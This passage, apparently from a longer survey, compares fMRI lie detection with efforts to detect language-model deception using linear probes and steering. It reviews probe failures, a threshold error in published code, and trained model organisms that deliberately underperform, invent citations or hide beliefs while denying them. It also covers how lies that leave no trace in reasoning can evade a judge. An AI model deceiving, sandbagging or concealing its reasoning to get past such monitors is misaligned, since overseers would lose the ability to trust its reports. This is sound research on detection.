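Some experiments had a more basic flaw. In one that Farah and colleagues discuss, two analyses of the same data distinguished individual lies from individual truths with 78% and 88% accuracy. But participants made the movement for a truthful answer much less often than the movement for a lie, so the analyses might have been detecting a rare movement rather than honesty.

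In *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the concealed information test* (2008), Hakun and colleagues had three people each choose a number and later view a series of numbers in the scanner. When they denied having chosen their number, their prefrontal and parietal cortex became more active than for the other numbers, as in earlier studies of lying. The same thing happened in all three when they just looked at the numbers and said nothing. People may pay more attention to a number they have chosen, whether or not they lie about it.

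The sample of three people is tiny, and attention may not fully explain the results. When the participants gave an irrelevant response instead of a lie, only one frontal area was active in all of them. Still, the experiment shows that the usual pattern can appear without a lie, because it appeared while participants silently looked at numbers.

In *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information rely on memory-related effects*, Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then scanned them while they looked at these and other items. People pressed a button for every item, so they could not lie. The memorised items still produced more activity than the others in prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying.

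The mock theft has the same problem. Someone who took the ring has handled it, hidden it and thought about it, and has done none of this with the watch. Subtracting brain activity during the true denial from activity during the false one leaves the effects of those memories along with any effect of lying. A better statistical method cannot separate the two if every lie in the data is about a familiar object and every truthful answer is about an unfamiliar one.

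Another objection is that people who follow an instruction to lie are cooperating with an experimenter who already knows the truth. Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton avoided this in 2009 by giving people a chance to cheat. They told participants they were studying whether people could foresee the results of coin flips, and paid them for correct predictions. Participants recorded their predictions beforehand in some trials, but in others they kept them to themselves and reported afterwards whether they had been right. Greene and Paxton classified people as dishonest if they reported implausibly many correct predictions.

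*fMRI and Lie Detection* (Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues, 2016) reports that prefrontal activity rose in the dishonest group when people took the opportunity to claim a win. It rose even more when they passed up the opportunity and admitted a loss. The honest group showed no significant effect when they reported losses. A lie detector based on prefrontal activity would therefore have responded most strongly to habitual cheats who were telling the truth. The activity might have come from resisting temptation or from considering a lie, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. It also can't identify individual lies, because some of the wins that dishonest people claimed were real.

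A practised lie may take too little effort for a brain scan to detect. Farah and colleagues cite an early study in which memorised lies produced less activity than spontaneous ones in every region linked to deception except one associated with retrieving memories. A guilty suspect who has told the same story for months may repeat it easily, while an innocent witness may struggle to describe something horrible. Accuracy can also fall when people try to defeat the test.

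### From group averages to suspects

Most of these studies averaged over many people, but a court or an employer wants to know whether one particular person is lying. Studies that tried to classify individuals reported accuracies of 69% to 100%, usually by comparing a person's lies with the same person's truthful answers. This is much easier than deciding whether someone is lying at all, since the researchers already know that each person has both lied and told the truth.

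Kozel and colleagues tried the harder task in 2009. They tested 36 people on a first mock crime and kept the 25 whose lies their method correctly detected. Some of the 25 then committed a second mock crime, and all 25 denied it. The method detected everyone who was guilty, but it also classified 67% of the innocent people as lying.

How much an alarm means depends on how common liars are. Let *p* be the share of people who are lying, *s* the share of liars whom the test flags, and *f* the share of honest people whom it flags. The chance that a flagged person is lying is

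*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Farah and colleagues imagine giving Kozel's test to 101 people, one of whom is lying. The test flags the liar and 67 of the 100 honest people, so only 1 of the 68 people flagged (less than 1.5%) is a liar. If half of the people tested were lying, about 60% of those flagged would be liars. With one liar in 101, the test would have to flag only 1% of honest people for even half of those flagged to be liars.

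A negative result looks more useful, because all 33 people the test clears in the example are honest, but that depends on the 100% detection rate. Kozel and colleagues measured this rate only in people on whom their method had already worked. It had failed on 11 of the original 36, and there is no reason to expect it to catch such people if they lied about another crime.

Two companies began selling fMRI lie detection in 2006. One of them, Cephos, used a method based on Kozel's. In 2010 a judge in an employment discrimination case refused to admit a Cephos scan supporting a witness, mainly because deciding whom to believe is the jury's job.

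The most detailed ruling concerned Lorne Semrau, whom the US government had charged with healthcare fraud. He denied intending to break the law and offered a Cephos scan as evidence that he was telling the truth. One of his three sessions had indicated deception, but the company discounted it because he was tired. Kozel's test had often flagged innocent people, so failing one session was weak evidence against him. But the favourable sessions are also less convincing if the company can set aside an unfavourable one. Wagner and colleagues report that the head of Cephos conceded Semrau might have lied in answer to some of the most important questions.

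The trial court excluded the scan, partly because the method had no known error rate outside the laboratory and Semrau's situation differed greatly from the experiments. In September 2012 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in *United States v. Semrau*, which raised a question no court of appeal had faced before. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) notes that the judges relied on two rules, one on the reliability of scientific evidence and one on weighing its value against the risk of prejudice. They left open whether a better technology could be admitted in future. A Maryland judge also rejected a scan in a murder case that year, because scientists did not generally accept the method.

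### Separating deception from selfishness

A test can be accurate in an experiment and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a measure has discriminant validity if it does not track things it is not supposed to measure. A pregnancy test, for example, detects a hormone that some cancers also raise. It works well in most people, but it would do badly at telling pregnant women from patients with those cancers.

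Lee, Niu and colleagues built a comparable test for deception in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024). They analysed scans of 33 people who each played two games as the "sender". In both games, the sender saw two ways of dividing money, such as $10 for the sender and $7 for the receiver, or the reverse. The receiver could not see the amounts and had only the sender's message to guide their choice between the two.

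In the deception game, the sender had to say which option would earn the receiver more, and so could get the larger share only by naming the wrong one. In the control game, the sender said "I prefer that you choose option A" or the same about option B. This could be just as selfish, but it made no claim about the receiver's earnings. Senders recommended the option that was better for themselves less often when doing so required a lie (54.6% of the time) than in the control game (61.9%).

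Lee and colleagues trained a decoder on brain scans of 32 people playing the deception game and tested it on the remaining person, repeating this until they had tested all 33. For each person, the decoder had to distinguish the average scan during deceptive choices from the average scan during honest ones. It was right for 26 people (78.8%). The researchers then gave the same decoder scans from the control game, where nobody had lied, and it distinguished selfish from generous choices for 23 people (69.7%). The difference between the two success rates was well within what chance could produce.

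The decoder had therefore learned much that was not specific to deception. It might have been responding to self-interest, unease about being unfair, or thoughts about what the receiver would do.

Single choices were much harder to classify. Lee and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even before any correction for selfishness, the decoder scored 0.566 in the deception game and 0.554 in the control game, too low to be of much use for judging one answer.

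They next tried to remove the part of the signal that the two games shared, with a method they call dual-goal tuning. The first goal is to predict deception, and the second is to do no better than chance in the control game. It works as follows:

1. Train a decoder on the deception game. This produces a list of weights, *b*, with one weight for each voxel. To score a choice, the decoder multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight and adds up the results.
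2. In the control game, calculate how strongly each voxel's activity goes up or down with selfish choices. Call this list *c*.
3. Multiply the matching entries of *b* and *c* and add up the results to get *b*·*c*. If the total is positive, the decoder tends to give selfish choices higher scores even when they involve no deception.
4. Subtract a multiple of *c* from the weights to get a new decoder, *b*′ = *b* − *t*(*b*·*c* / *c*·*c*)*c*.
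5. Choose the number *t* so that the new scores are unrelated to selfishness in people whose data did not contribute to the weights.

Suppose there are only two voxels. A selfish choice without deception raises their activity by (1, 1), and a selfish lie raises it by (2, 1). A simple decoder might use the lie's pattern as its weights, *b* = (2, 1). It would score the lie 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and the selfish choice 2 + 1 = 3. With *c* = (1, 1) and *t* = 1, *b*·*c* is 3 and *c*·*c* is 2, so the new weights are (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The selfish choice now scores 0 and the lie scores 0.5. The remaining signal is much smaller, but it no longer responds to selfishness alone.

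In the real data, the correction almost eliminated the correlation between the decoder's scores and selfish choices in the control game. The AUROC for single deceptive choices barely fell, from 0.566 to 0.560. Lee and colleagues then tested the decoders on a mix of deceptive choices from one game and selfish choices from the other. The corrected decoder scored 0.533, a very small but statistically significant effect. None of the other decoders they tried did better than chance.

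One alternative was to leave out the voxels that tracked selfishness most strongly, but this removed much of the deception signal along with the confounding one. The two signals apparently occupied many of the same voxels but formed different patterns across them, like deception and French in the example with four neurons. Each voxel contains many neurons, though, so the scans can't show whether the same cells were involved. The correction doesn't depend on anything specific to brains, so researchers could also apply it to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations.

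Lee and colleagues also repeated the analysis in small spheres of 33 voxels throughout the brain. After the correction, activity at the left occipital pole, part of the visual cortex, no longer predicted deception. Activity still predicted it in other areas, including the superior frontal gyrus and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, both of which earlier studies had linked to lying.

These areas may still not be specific to deception. The correction accounts only for processes that the control game involves, and that game gave players no true or false statements to consider. The researchers acknowledge that some areas might be responding to judging whether a message is true. A further control could have players evaluate such messages without any chance to deceive. Until someone runs tests like this, the remaining signal is best described as the difference between these two games after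 allowing for selfishness.

### Deceiving with the truth

People can also deceive by saying something true that they expect the listener to disbelieve. Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, give the example of an army that announces its real plan of attack, hoping the enemy will take it for a trick. They scanned people playing 90 rounds of a game similar to Lee's. After each message, the sender predicted which option the receiver would choose. The researchers counted a true message as "sophisticated deception" if the sender expected the receiver not to follow it.

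Such messages resembled lies more than ordinary honesty in two ways. Senders took about 2.6 seconds over both lies and sophisticated deception, compared with 2.45 seconds over plain truths. Both kinds of deception also produced more activity than plain truth in several of the same brain regions, including the right temporo-parietal junction, which researchers associate with working out what other people think. This junction was more active on both sides of the brain during sophisticated deception than during plain lies.

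This fits the idea that misleading someone with the truth requires more thought about the listener than a simple lie does. Volz and colleagues go further and conclude that brain activity can reveal a sender's intention to deceive. But they compared averages across a group and did not try to identify individual deceptive messages. The temporo-parietal junction would presumably also be active in someone thinking hard about how to make a listener understand them.

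The deception label is also doubtful. In some rounds the same option was better for both players, so a sender gained nothing from being disbelieved. Senders still expected the receiver to ignore 31.7% of the true messages they sent in those rounds, and all of these count as deception under the researchers' definition. Some of the senders may have been honest but doubted that anyone would believe them.

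## Reading deception from a model's activations

A probe tries to distinguish lies from honest answers using a language model's activations, as Lee and colleagues' decoder did using brain scans. The data are far better because researchers can record every activation exactly and repeat the measurement as often as they like. But like a brain decoder, a probe will use anything that happens to differ between the lies and the honest answers in its training data.

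### How a linear probe works

Researchers run the model on examples of deception and honesty and record the activations at one layer, usually in the residual stream. Each token gives a list of numbers *x*. A linear probe scores the token as

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *w* contains one weight for each entry and *b* is a constant that moves all the scores up or down. The score for a whole response is usually the average over its tokens.

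The simplest way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations in the honest examples from the average in the deceptive ones. Logistic regression, the more common method, converts each score into a probability of deception, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)), and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. It also penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can otherwise fit chance patterns in the data.

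The training examples often come in contrasting pairs. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe the usual method in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They took 306 true facts, such as the reclassification of Pluto as a dwarf planet, and presented each one twice as the model's own words. The system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) told the model that it was an honest assistant in one version and a deceptive one in the other. They cut the last five words off each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained the probe only on what remained.

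Both versions contain the same words at the tokens the probe reads, so the probe can't distinguish them by vocabulary. It is meant to detect the model's intention to finish the sentence deceptively, but attention heads can also copy other information from the system prompt into those tokens. A prompt about a deceptive assistant may also suggest a villain, a work of fiction or just the word "deceptive", and the probe may detect one of these instead.

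A probe also needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Researchers commonly choose one that flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests unrelated to deception, but the false alarm rate may be much higher for other kinds of honest replies.

### An early success and its correction

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used this recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on simple facts and tested it on very different cases, where Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading, underperformed on purpose in safety evaluations, or played characters with a reason to lie. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. They reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set for 1% false alarms on ordinary chat.

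The second result has not held up as well. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work in 2026, they could reproduce the reported figures only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe classifies a response by its average score across tokens, so the threshold should come from the averages of ordinary responses. The code instead pooled the tokens from those responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in the role-playing test, down from 96%.

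Pooling tokens across replies can make the threshold too low. Suppose 98 of 100 honest replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring 4. A threshold just above 0 flags 10 of the 9,810 tokens, or about 0.1%, but it flags both short replies, which is 2% of the replies and double the 1% target.

The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks responses, but it matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the alarm. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive and an overseer scans a million. A probe that catches 96% would miss 40 of the 1,000 deceptive responses, and one that catches 73.2% would miss 268. Either probe would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten flagged responses would be honest.

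A probe's performance also depends on the model and on how closely the test resembles the training data. On the same role-playing test, Bajwa and Poesio reached an AUROC of 0.706 with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.964 in the original work. They consider the difference in model size a plausible explanation. But four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on another test they had not been trained on, a set of 54 examples. In these examples, as in the training pairs, the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the prompt differed.

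### Readable does not mean used

A probe may read a signal that the model never uses. The residual stream carries old information forward, so a probe at layer 40 could read something that an attention head wrote at layer 10 and that no component has used since.

A signal that accompanies deception without playing a part in it may be good enough for an alarm, but it could disappear after further training while the deception continued. It also gives little guidance about what to remove from the model.

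Researchers can test whether a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour by adding it to the activations. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, a logistic regression probe was the best detector of deception on unfamiliar examples. But adding its direction changed the model's judgements of whether a dialogue was deceptive less than adding the difference between the average activations for deceptive and non-deceptive examples. Adding either direction did little to make the model's own replies more deceptive. The direction that best detects a property may therefore be a poor guide to what produces it.

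### One direction or a hundred

If a model represented deception along a single direction, removing that direction should stop a probe from detecting deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Caught in the Act* on six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They instructed the models to argue for correct or incorrect answers to exam questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on the larger ones and more than 90% on a larger model trained for reasoning. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the model, and then declined slightly.

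They then removed the direction that the probe had found and trained another probe on what was left. The removal replaces each list of activations *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*,

so that every example scores the same along *w*. They repeated these steps until a new probe could only guess. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two of the larger ones.

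A single signal can survive many rounds of removal, so needing up to a hundred rounds doesn't show that these models have that many ways of deceiving. Suppose that a lie always adds (1, 1) to two activations, and that a probe trained on a limited sample learns the weights (2, 1). Then *w*·*x* is 3 and *w*·*w* is 5, so the removal subtracts 0.6 × (2, 1) and leaves (−0.2, 0.4). A second probe can read that remainder, which raises the count to two even though there was only one signal. If the first probe had learned (1, 1), one removal would have been enough. With thousands of activations and imperfect probes, some of the signal is likely to remain after each of many rounds.

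Arguments for wrong answers may also be vaguer or less fluent than arguments for right ones, and a probe could detect each difference separately. The count therefore measures how hard it is to erase the difference between two sets of texts, and is weak evidence of how many mechanisms produced it. Boxo and colleagues also accept that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. A student debater arguing an assigned side is not trying to fool anyone about what she thinks.

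Another experiment suggests that the useful part of the signal takes up only a few directions. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing lies and tested them on other kinds of deception. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and searched the top 100 for a small set that would help the probe transfer. Between 8 and 15 were enough, depending on the test. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for hiding insider trading in a report, and from 0.61 to 0.83 for deliberate underperformance. The ordinary probe had relied most heavily on components that did not transfer.

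The search used labelled examples from the new setting, which an overseer facing an unknown kind of deception would not have. When Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to choose the components from descriptions alone, its choices closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for underperformance. The sets of components also differed between settings, and only five components appeared in more than one. Each kind of deception had a low-dimensional signal, but it was not obviously the same signal for all of them.

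In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised directions for truthfulness. They trained probes to separate true from false statements in five areas, including logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one area worked on the others. But these probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) when a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, including these sycophantic lies. After removing several such general directions, they still found others that worked in one area and were nearly useless elsewhere.

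A general direction can exist for a trivial reason, though. If factual lies add (1, 0) to two activations and sycophantic lies add (0, 1), both raise the projection onto (1, 1) by the same amount, even if the model has two unrelated signals and never combines them. Ying and colleagues consider this as one possible explanation for a puzzling result. Steering along most of the specialised directions improved a model's preference for correct answers, but steering along the general direction worsened it. The effects were small and the test used only factual questions, so this is weak evidence about deception, but it does show that an excellent detector need not correspond to anything the model itself uses.

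The same kind of deception may look different in a model's activations when the model has not been told to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception overlap only partially.

### Matching the probe to the lie

If several directions carry deception, the choice of training examples should affect which one a probe finds. To measure this effect, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts that the model stated, the tokens that the probe read and the layer. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. Prompts dominated to almost the same degree in Llama 3.3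 70B.

These shares depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor. They compared many prompts but only three layers in Gemma, so the result does not mean that deception is equally readable everywhere in the model. Small changes in the instructions can still produce a very different detector, which is worrying if the detectors are all supposed to identify the same thing.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard prompt gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, which they chose using separate data, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

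That last figure is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results. Even if all 16 probes were equally good, the best score on a noisy test would beat the average. To check how much was luck, they split each dataset in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. They also wrote new examples of each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 types, but was among the three best for only eight. So matching the probe to the type helps, but a probe's name is only a rough guide to what it detects.

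Many of the probes were near duplicates. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms were so closely correlated that these probes probably read much the same direction. The probes for bluffing, concealment and outright lies formed a looser group. The sixteen words for deception therefore seem to correspond to at most a handful of directions in this model.

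In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked it whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when a model departs from what its role requires, here by failing to protect the company. If so, the probe could give an overseer false alarms about honest answers.

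### When probes get lies backwards

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open-weight models rather than scripted by experimenters. In the lies, a model may make false claims about itself, deny knowing the user's gender, pick a wrong answer to a question about hazardous biology or computing, or deny knowing an answer it gave correctly elsewhere. Probes trained on contrasting pairs performed close to chance on most of the datasets when false alarms on ordinary requests were limited to 1%.

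In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several types of probe on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. More complicated probes did not consistently outperform logistic regression, nor did sparse autoencoder features consistently outperform raw activations. The best layer to probe depended on the type of lie. Moving from an early layer of a Mistral model to a later one raised the logistic probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 for false claims about the model itself, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 for wrong answers to hazardous questions.

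Some of the low scores for hazardous questions may come from bad labels. Cooney and colleagues had another model check that dataset's official answers, and it disagreed with 34% of them in the examples labelled as lies. A model that contradicts a wrong official answer may be telling the truth.

On denials of hazardous knowledge, five probe designs scored between 0.12 and 0.19, much worse than guessing, because they consistently rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing a probe's sign would correct this but make it rank the other kinds of lie backwards. We know the activations contained information that distinguishes these lies from honest answers, because another probe, trained on some of the lies using activations from after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the rest.

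Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents an ordinary fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe happens to give low scores to sentences like "I do not know". That would make it appear to have honesty reversed, because 125 of the 139 lies in the Llama version of this dataset are denials of knowledge (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, *The Geometry of Lies*, 2026). Ranking the replies only by whether they deny knowledge would give an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

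To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They tested directions based on the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. These directions had looked promising on the benchmark as a whole. On the identical sentences, at the middle layer of Llama, they separated lies from honest answers no better than random directions would, because they had mainly been tracking the wording of denials.

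Al Zami and colleagues then tried to read what the model knows instead of whether it is lying. They wrote the same denials after 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and used the difference in activations as a direction. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in a fourth. The two sets of questions differed somewhat in topic and form, which may have contributed to the separation. Still, this test is more convincing than most because the wording of a reply could not reveal whether it was a lie.

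The knowledge direction does not detect deception by itself, because it would presumably be just as strong when the model has the knowledge and answers truthfully. It is evidence of a lie only when combined with the denial, so the detector has to compare the model's knowledge with its output.

These methods can't yet detect deception reliably. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on four models, allowing each to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. Every detector caught fewer than half of the lies in every model.

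### Models that were trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several tools in an audit, where even a moderate signal of general misbehaviour would be useful. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a goal of escaping. They tested mainly for the strong hope, with four detectors:

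- A version of the Apollo probe, trained on honest and deceptive prompts as described above.
- A "Did-You-Lie" probe, a new design that asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
- An older method that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no".
- A judge, in this case GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and any reasoning that the model wrote before answering, but not the system prompt.

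They first prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used 64 different prompts to induce lies and included only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging because it suggests that the signal gets clearer as models improve. However, the result only applies to models that were prompted to lie.

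Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They trained some to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Others deliberately gave wrong answers to mathematics questions asked in English, invented citations about AI safety, or gave uncritical praise to anyone who seemed to work at Anthropic. All of them discussed the behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers.

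To count as lying, these models also had to believe that their denials were false. Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. In one test, a model had to translate into French a sentence saying that the user was pleased with a trip to the bakery. The French adjective must be masculine or feminine, so the translation indicated which gender the model believed the user to be. Models trained from the newer Qwen showed the expected belief about gender in 78% of such tests, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

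The table gives the detectors' balanced accuracy on prompted lies and on the trained models. All figures are medians except the judge's figures for prompted lies, which are its scores on the two original Qwen models.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

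The two older detectors that do not read the reasoning fell to about chance. The Apollo probe did so partly because its threshold, set on ordinary chat, was in the wrong place. Its AUROC on the trained liars was still 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest answers. Someone with enough labelled examples of the model's lies could choose a better threshold, but an overseer looking for unknown lies would not have those examples.

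The detectors also seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, without training it to do so, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already scored close to chance, so they could not detect this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training seems to have hidden or changed the signal it relied on. More varied training pairs from Natarajan's group did not improve the Apollo approach, whose median score on the prompted trivia lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

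### Why the judge looks better than it is

The judge's score of 0.82 is by far the best on the trained liars, but the test was biased in its favour. Cooney and colleagues kept a lie only if the model's reasoning revealed its hidden belief, and the judge then read that same reasoning. They also did not ask the models to hide anything from someone reading their reasoning. The judge scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B when the lies were prompted and the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. A model that deceives without writing anything incriminating could be just as hard for the judge to catch.

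Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and the experimenters can verify the hidden belief in 60 of them by reading the reasoning. They discard the other 40. A judge that catches 54 of the 60 verified lies but only 4 of the discarded ones would have a measured success rate of 90% and a real rate of 58%.

The problem extends beyond this judge. Before researchers can use a false statement to test a lie detector, they have to show that the model believes the statement is false, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Such test sets therefore contain only lies that someone already knew how to expose in at least one setting, and they are least likely to include the most worrying deceptions.

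Researchers can make the test less circular by basing the labels on evidence the detector doesn't use. They might ask the model the same question when it has no reason to lie. But Smith and colleagues show that changing the context can change what a model appears to believe, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one could still be sincere. Researchers could instead train the model to hold a particular belief, but it may learn only to produce certain words. Reading the belief from the model's activations would require a reliable probe, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

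Most of these problems don't apply to the weak hope. To test whether a probe helps find sabotage, an auditor needs examples of sabotage, and can recognise them from what the model did. The probe would be useful if it flagged conversations containing sabotage more often than chance, even if it were responding to guilt, role play or anything else that accompanies misbehaviour.

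## Changing honesty and character by steering activations

Adding a direction to a model's activations, as Bajwa and Poesio did with their probes, is like stimulating a brain area with electricity. A change in behaviour after either intervention, or after editing a stored fact, is weak evidence of where the behaviour normally comes from.

### Voices and faces under the electrode

In 1934 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated in Montreal on J.V., a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy. She was awake, so she could tell him what she felt as he stimulated her brain to find the source of her seizures. When he stimulated the upper part of her right temporal lobe, she cried out that people were yelling at her. Penfield asked who, and she said she could hear her mother and brothers. A small number of his patients had vivid experiences like this. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking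 hands*, a history of brain stimulation, the experiences stopped when he switched off the current and returned when he switched it back on.

Penfield thought he had replayed a recording, and concluded that the brain keeps a permanent record of everything a person experiences. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in 1967 that an image can be vivid and familiar without being a memory, as in a dream. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, finds that later evidence fits Neisser's view at least as well as Penfield's. Patients reported voices or music only when surgeons stimulated places next to the auditory cortex, so the current may have produced a sensation of sound that J.V. then interpreted as her family shouting. In a controlled test, stimulating the same part of the temporal lobe made people more likely to "recognise" faces and lines they had not seen. Surgeons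 routinely stimulate the cortex when they remove tumours from awake patients, but they have published no reports of such memories from these operations for half a century.

Sjöberg does not consider the question settled, because nobody has an independent record of what happened to these patients. But even if J.V. was remembering a real event, her reaction would show only that current at that spot could trigger the memory, which could have been stored somewhere else.

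Stimulation gave a cleaner result for faces. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, tested a patient who had two electrodes, a centimetre apart, over face-selective parts of his right fusiform gyrus. When they applied current, the faces of people in the room looked "metamorphosed" to him. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Treating Seizures Leads to Face Blindness Discovery* (2012), Parvizi recalled that his own face looked to the patient like a totally different person's. Objects looked the same, and faces did not change when the researchers only pretended to stimulate or stimulated a nearby pair of electrodes. The patient could still name pictures of famous people about as well as usual, so the current disrupted only part of face perception.

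Later experiments showed that a site's response to faces only weakly predicts the effect of stimulating it. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical stimulation of the left and right human fusiform gyrus*, found face-selective sites on both sides of the brain in ten patients, but only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. Stimulation on the left produced other visual effects, such as flashes of light. Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, found that stimulation distorted how faces looked at only six of 24 face-selective sites. It had the same effect at three of 28 sites that were not face-selective, probably because the current spread to face-selective neighbours.

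Electrically stimulating one part of the brain can also change activity in distant parts. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, Angelini, Jacques and colleagues (2024) stimulated four face-selective sites in one patient while he watched a rapid series of pictures. Face-selective activity fell at distant sites, including some in the opposite hemisphere, while the general response to pictures hardly changed. The patient noticed no difference in what he saw.

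### Adding a direction to a model

To steer a language model, researchers change its activations *h* at one or more layers while it is running:

*h* ← *h* + *αv*.

Here *v* is a direction and *α* is a coefficient that sets how far to push. A positive coefficient adds the direction and a negative one subtracts it. The usual direction for deception is the same difference between averages that serves as the simplest probe:

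*v* = (average of *h* in deceptive examples) − (average of *h* in honest examples).

Researchers often scale *v* to length 1 so that *α* alone determines the size of the change. They can also limit the change to certain components. Merrill and Srivastava, for example, added an honest-minus-deceptive direction only at their selected attention heads.

Suppose deceptive responses have an average strength of 3 along *v* and honest ones average 1. Subtracting 2 moves the average deceptive response to 1, the honest average. But steering changes every response by the same amount, so it also moves the average honest response from 1 to −1, a value the model's activations may never have had during training. This is one reason large coefficients tend to produce incoherent text.

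Any large disturbance might change a model's answers, so experimenters compare the effect of *v* with that of random directions of the same length. This control is necessary but easy to pass, because a random direction usually has little to do with what the model is computing. Passing it does not show that *v* is specific to deception, since a direction for playing a villain might also make the model lie.

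### Instructed and spontaneous deception

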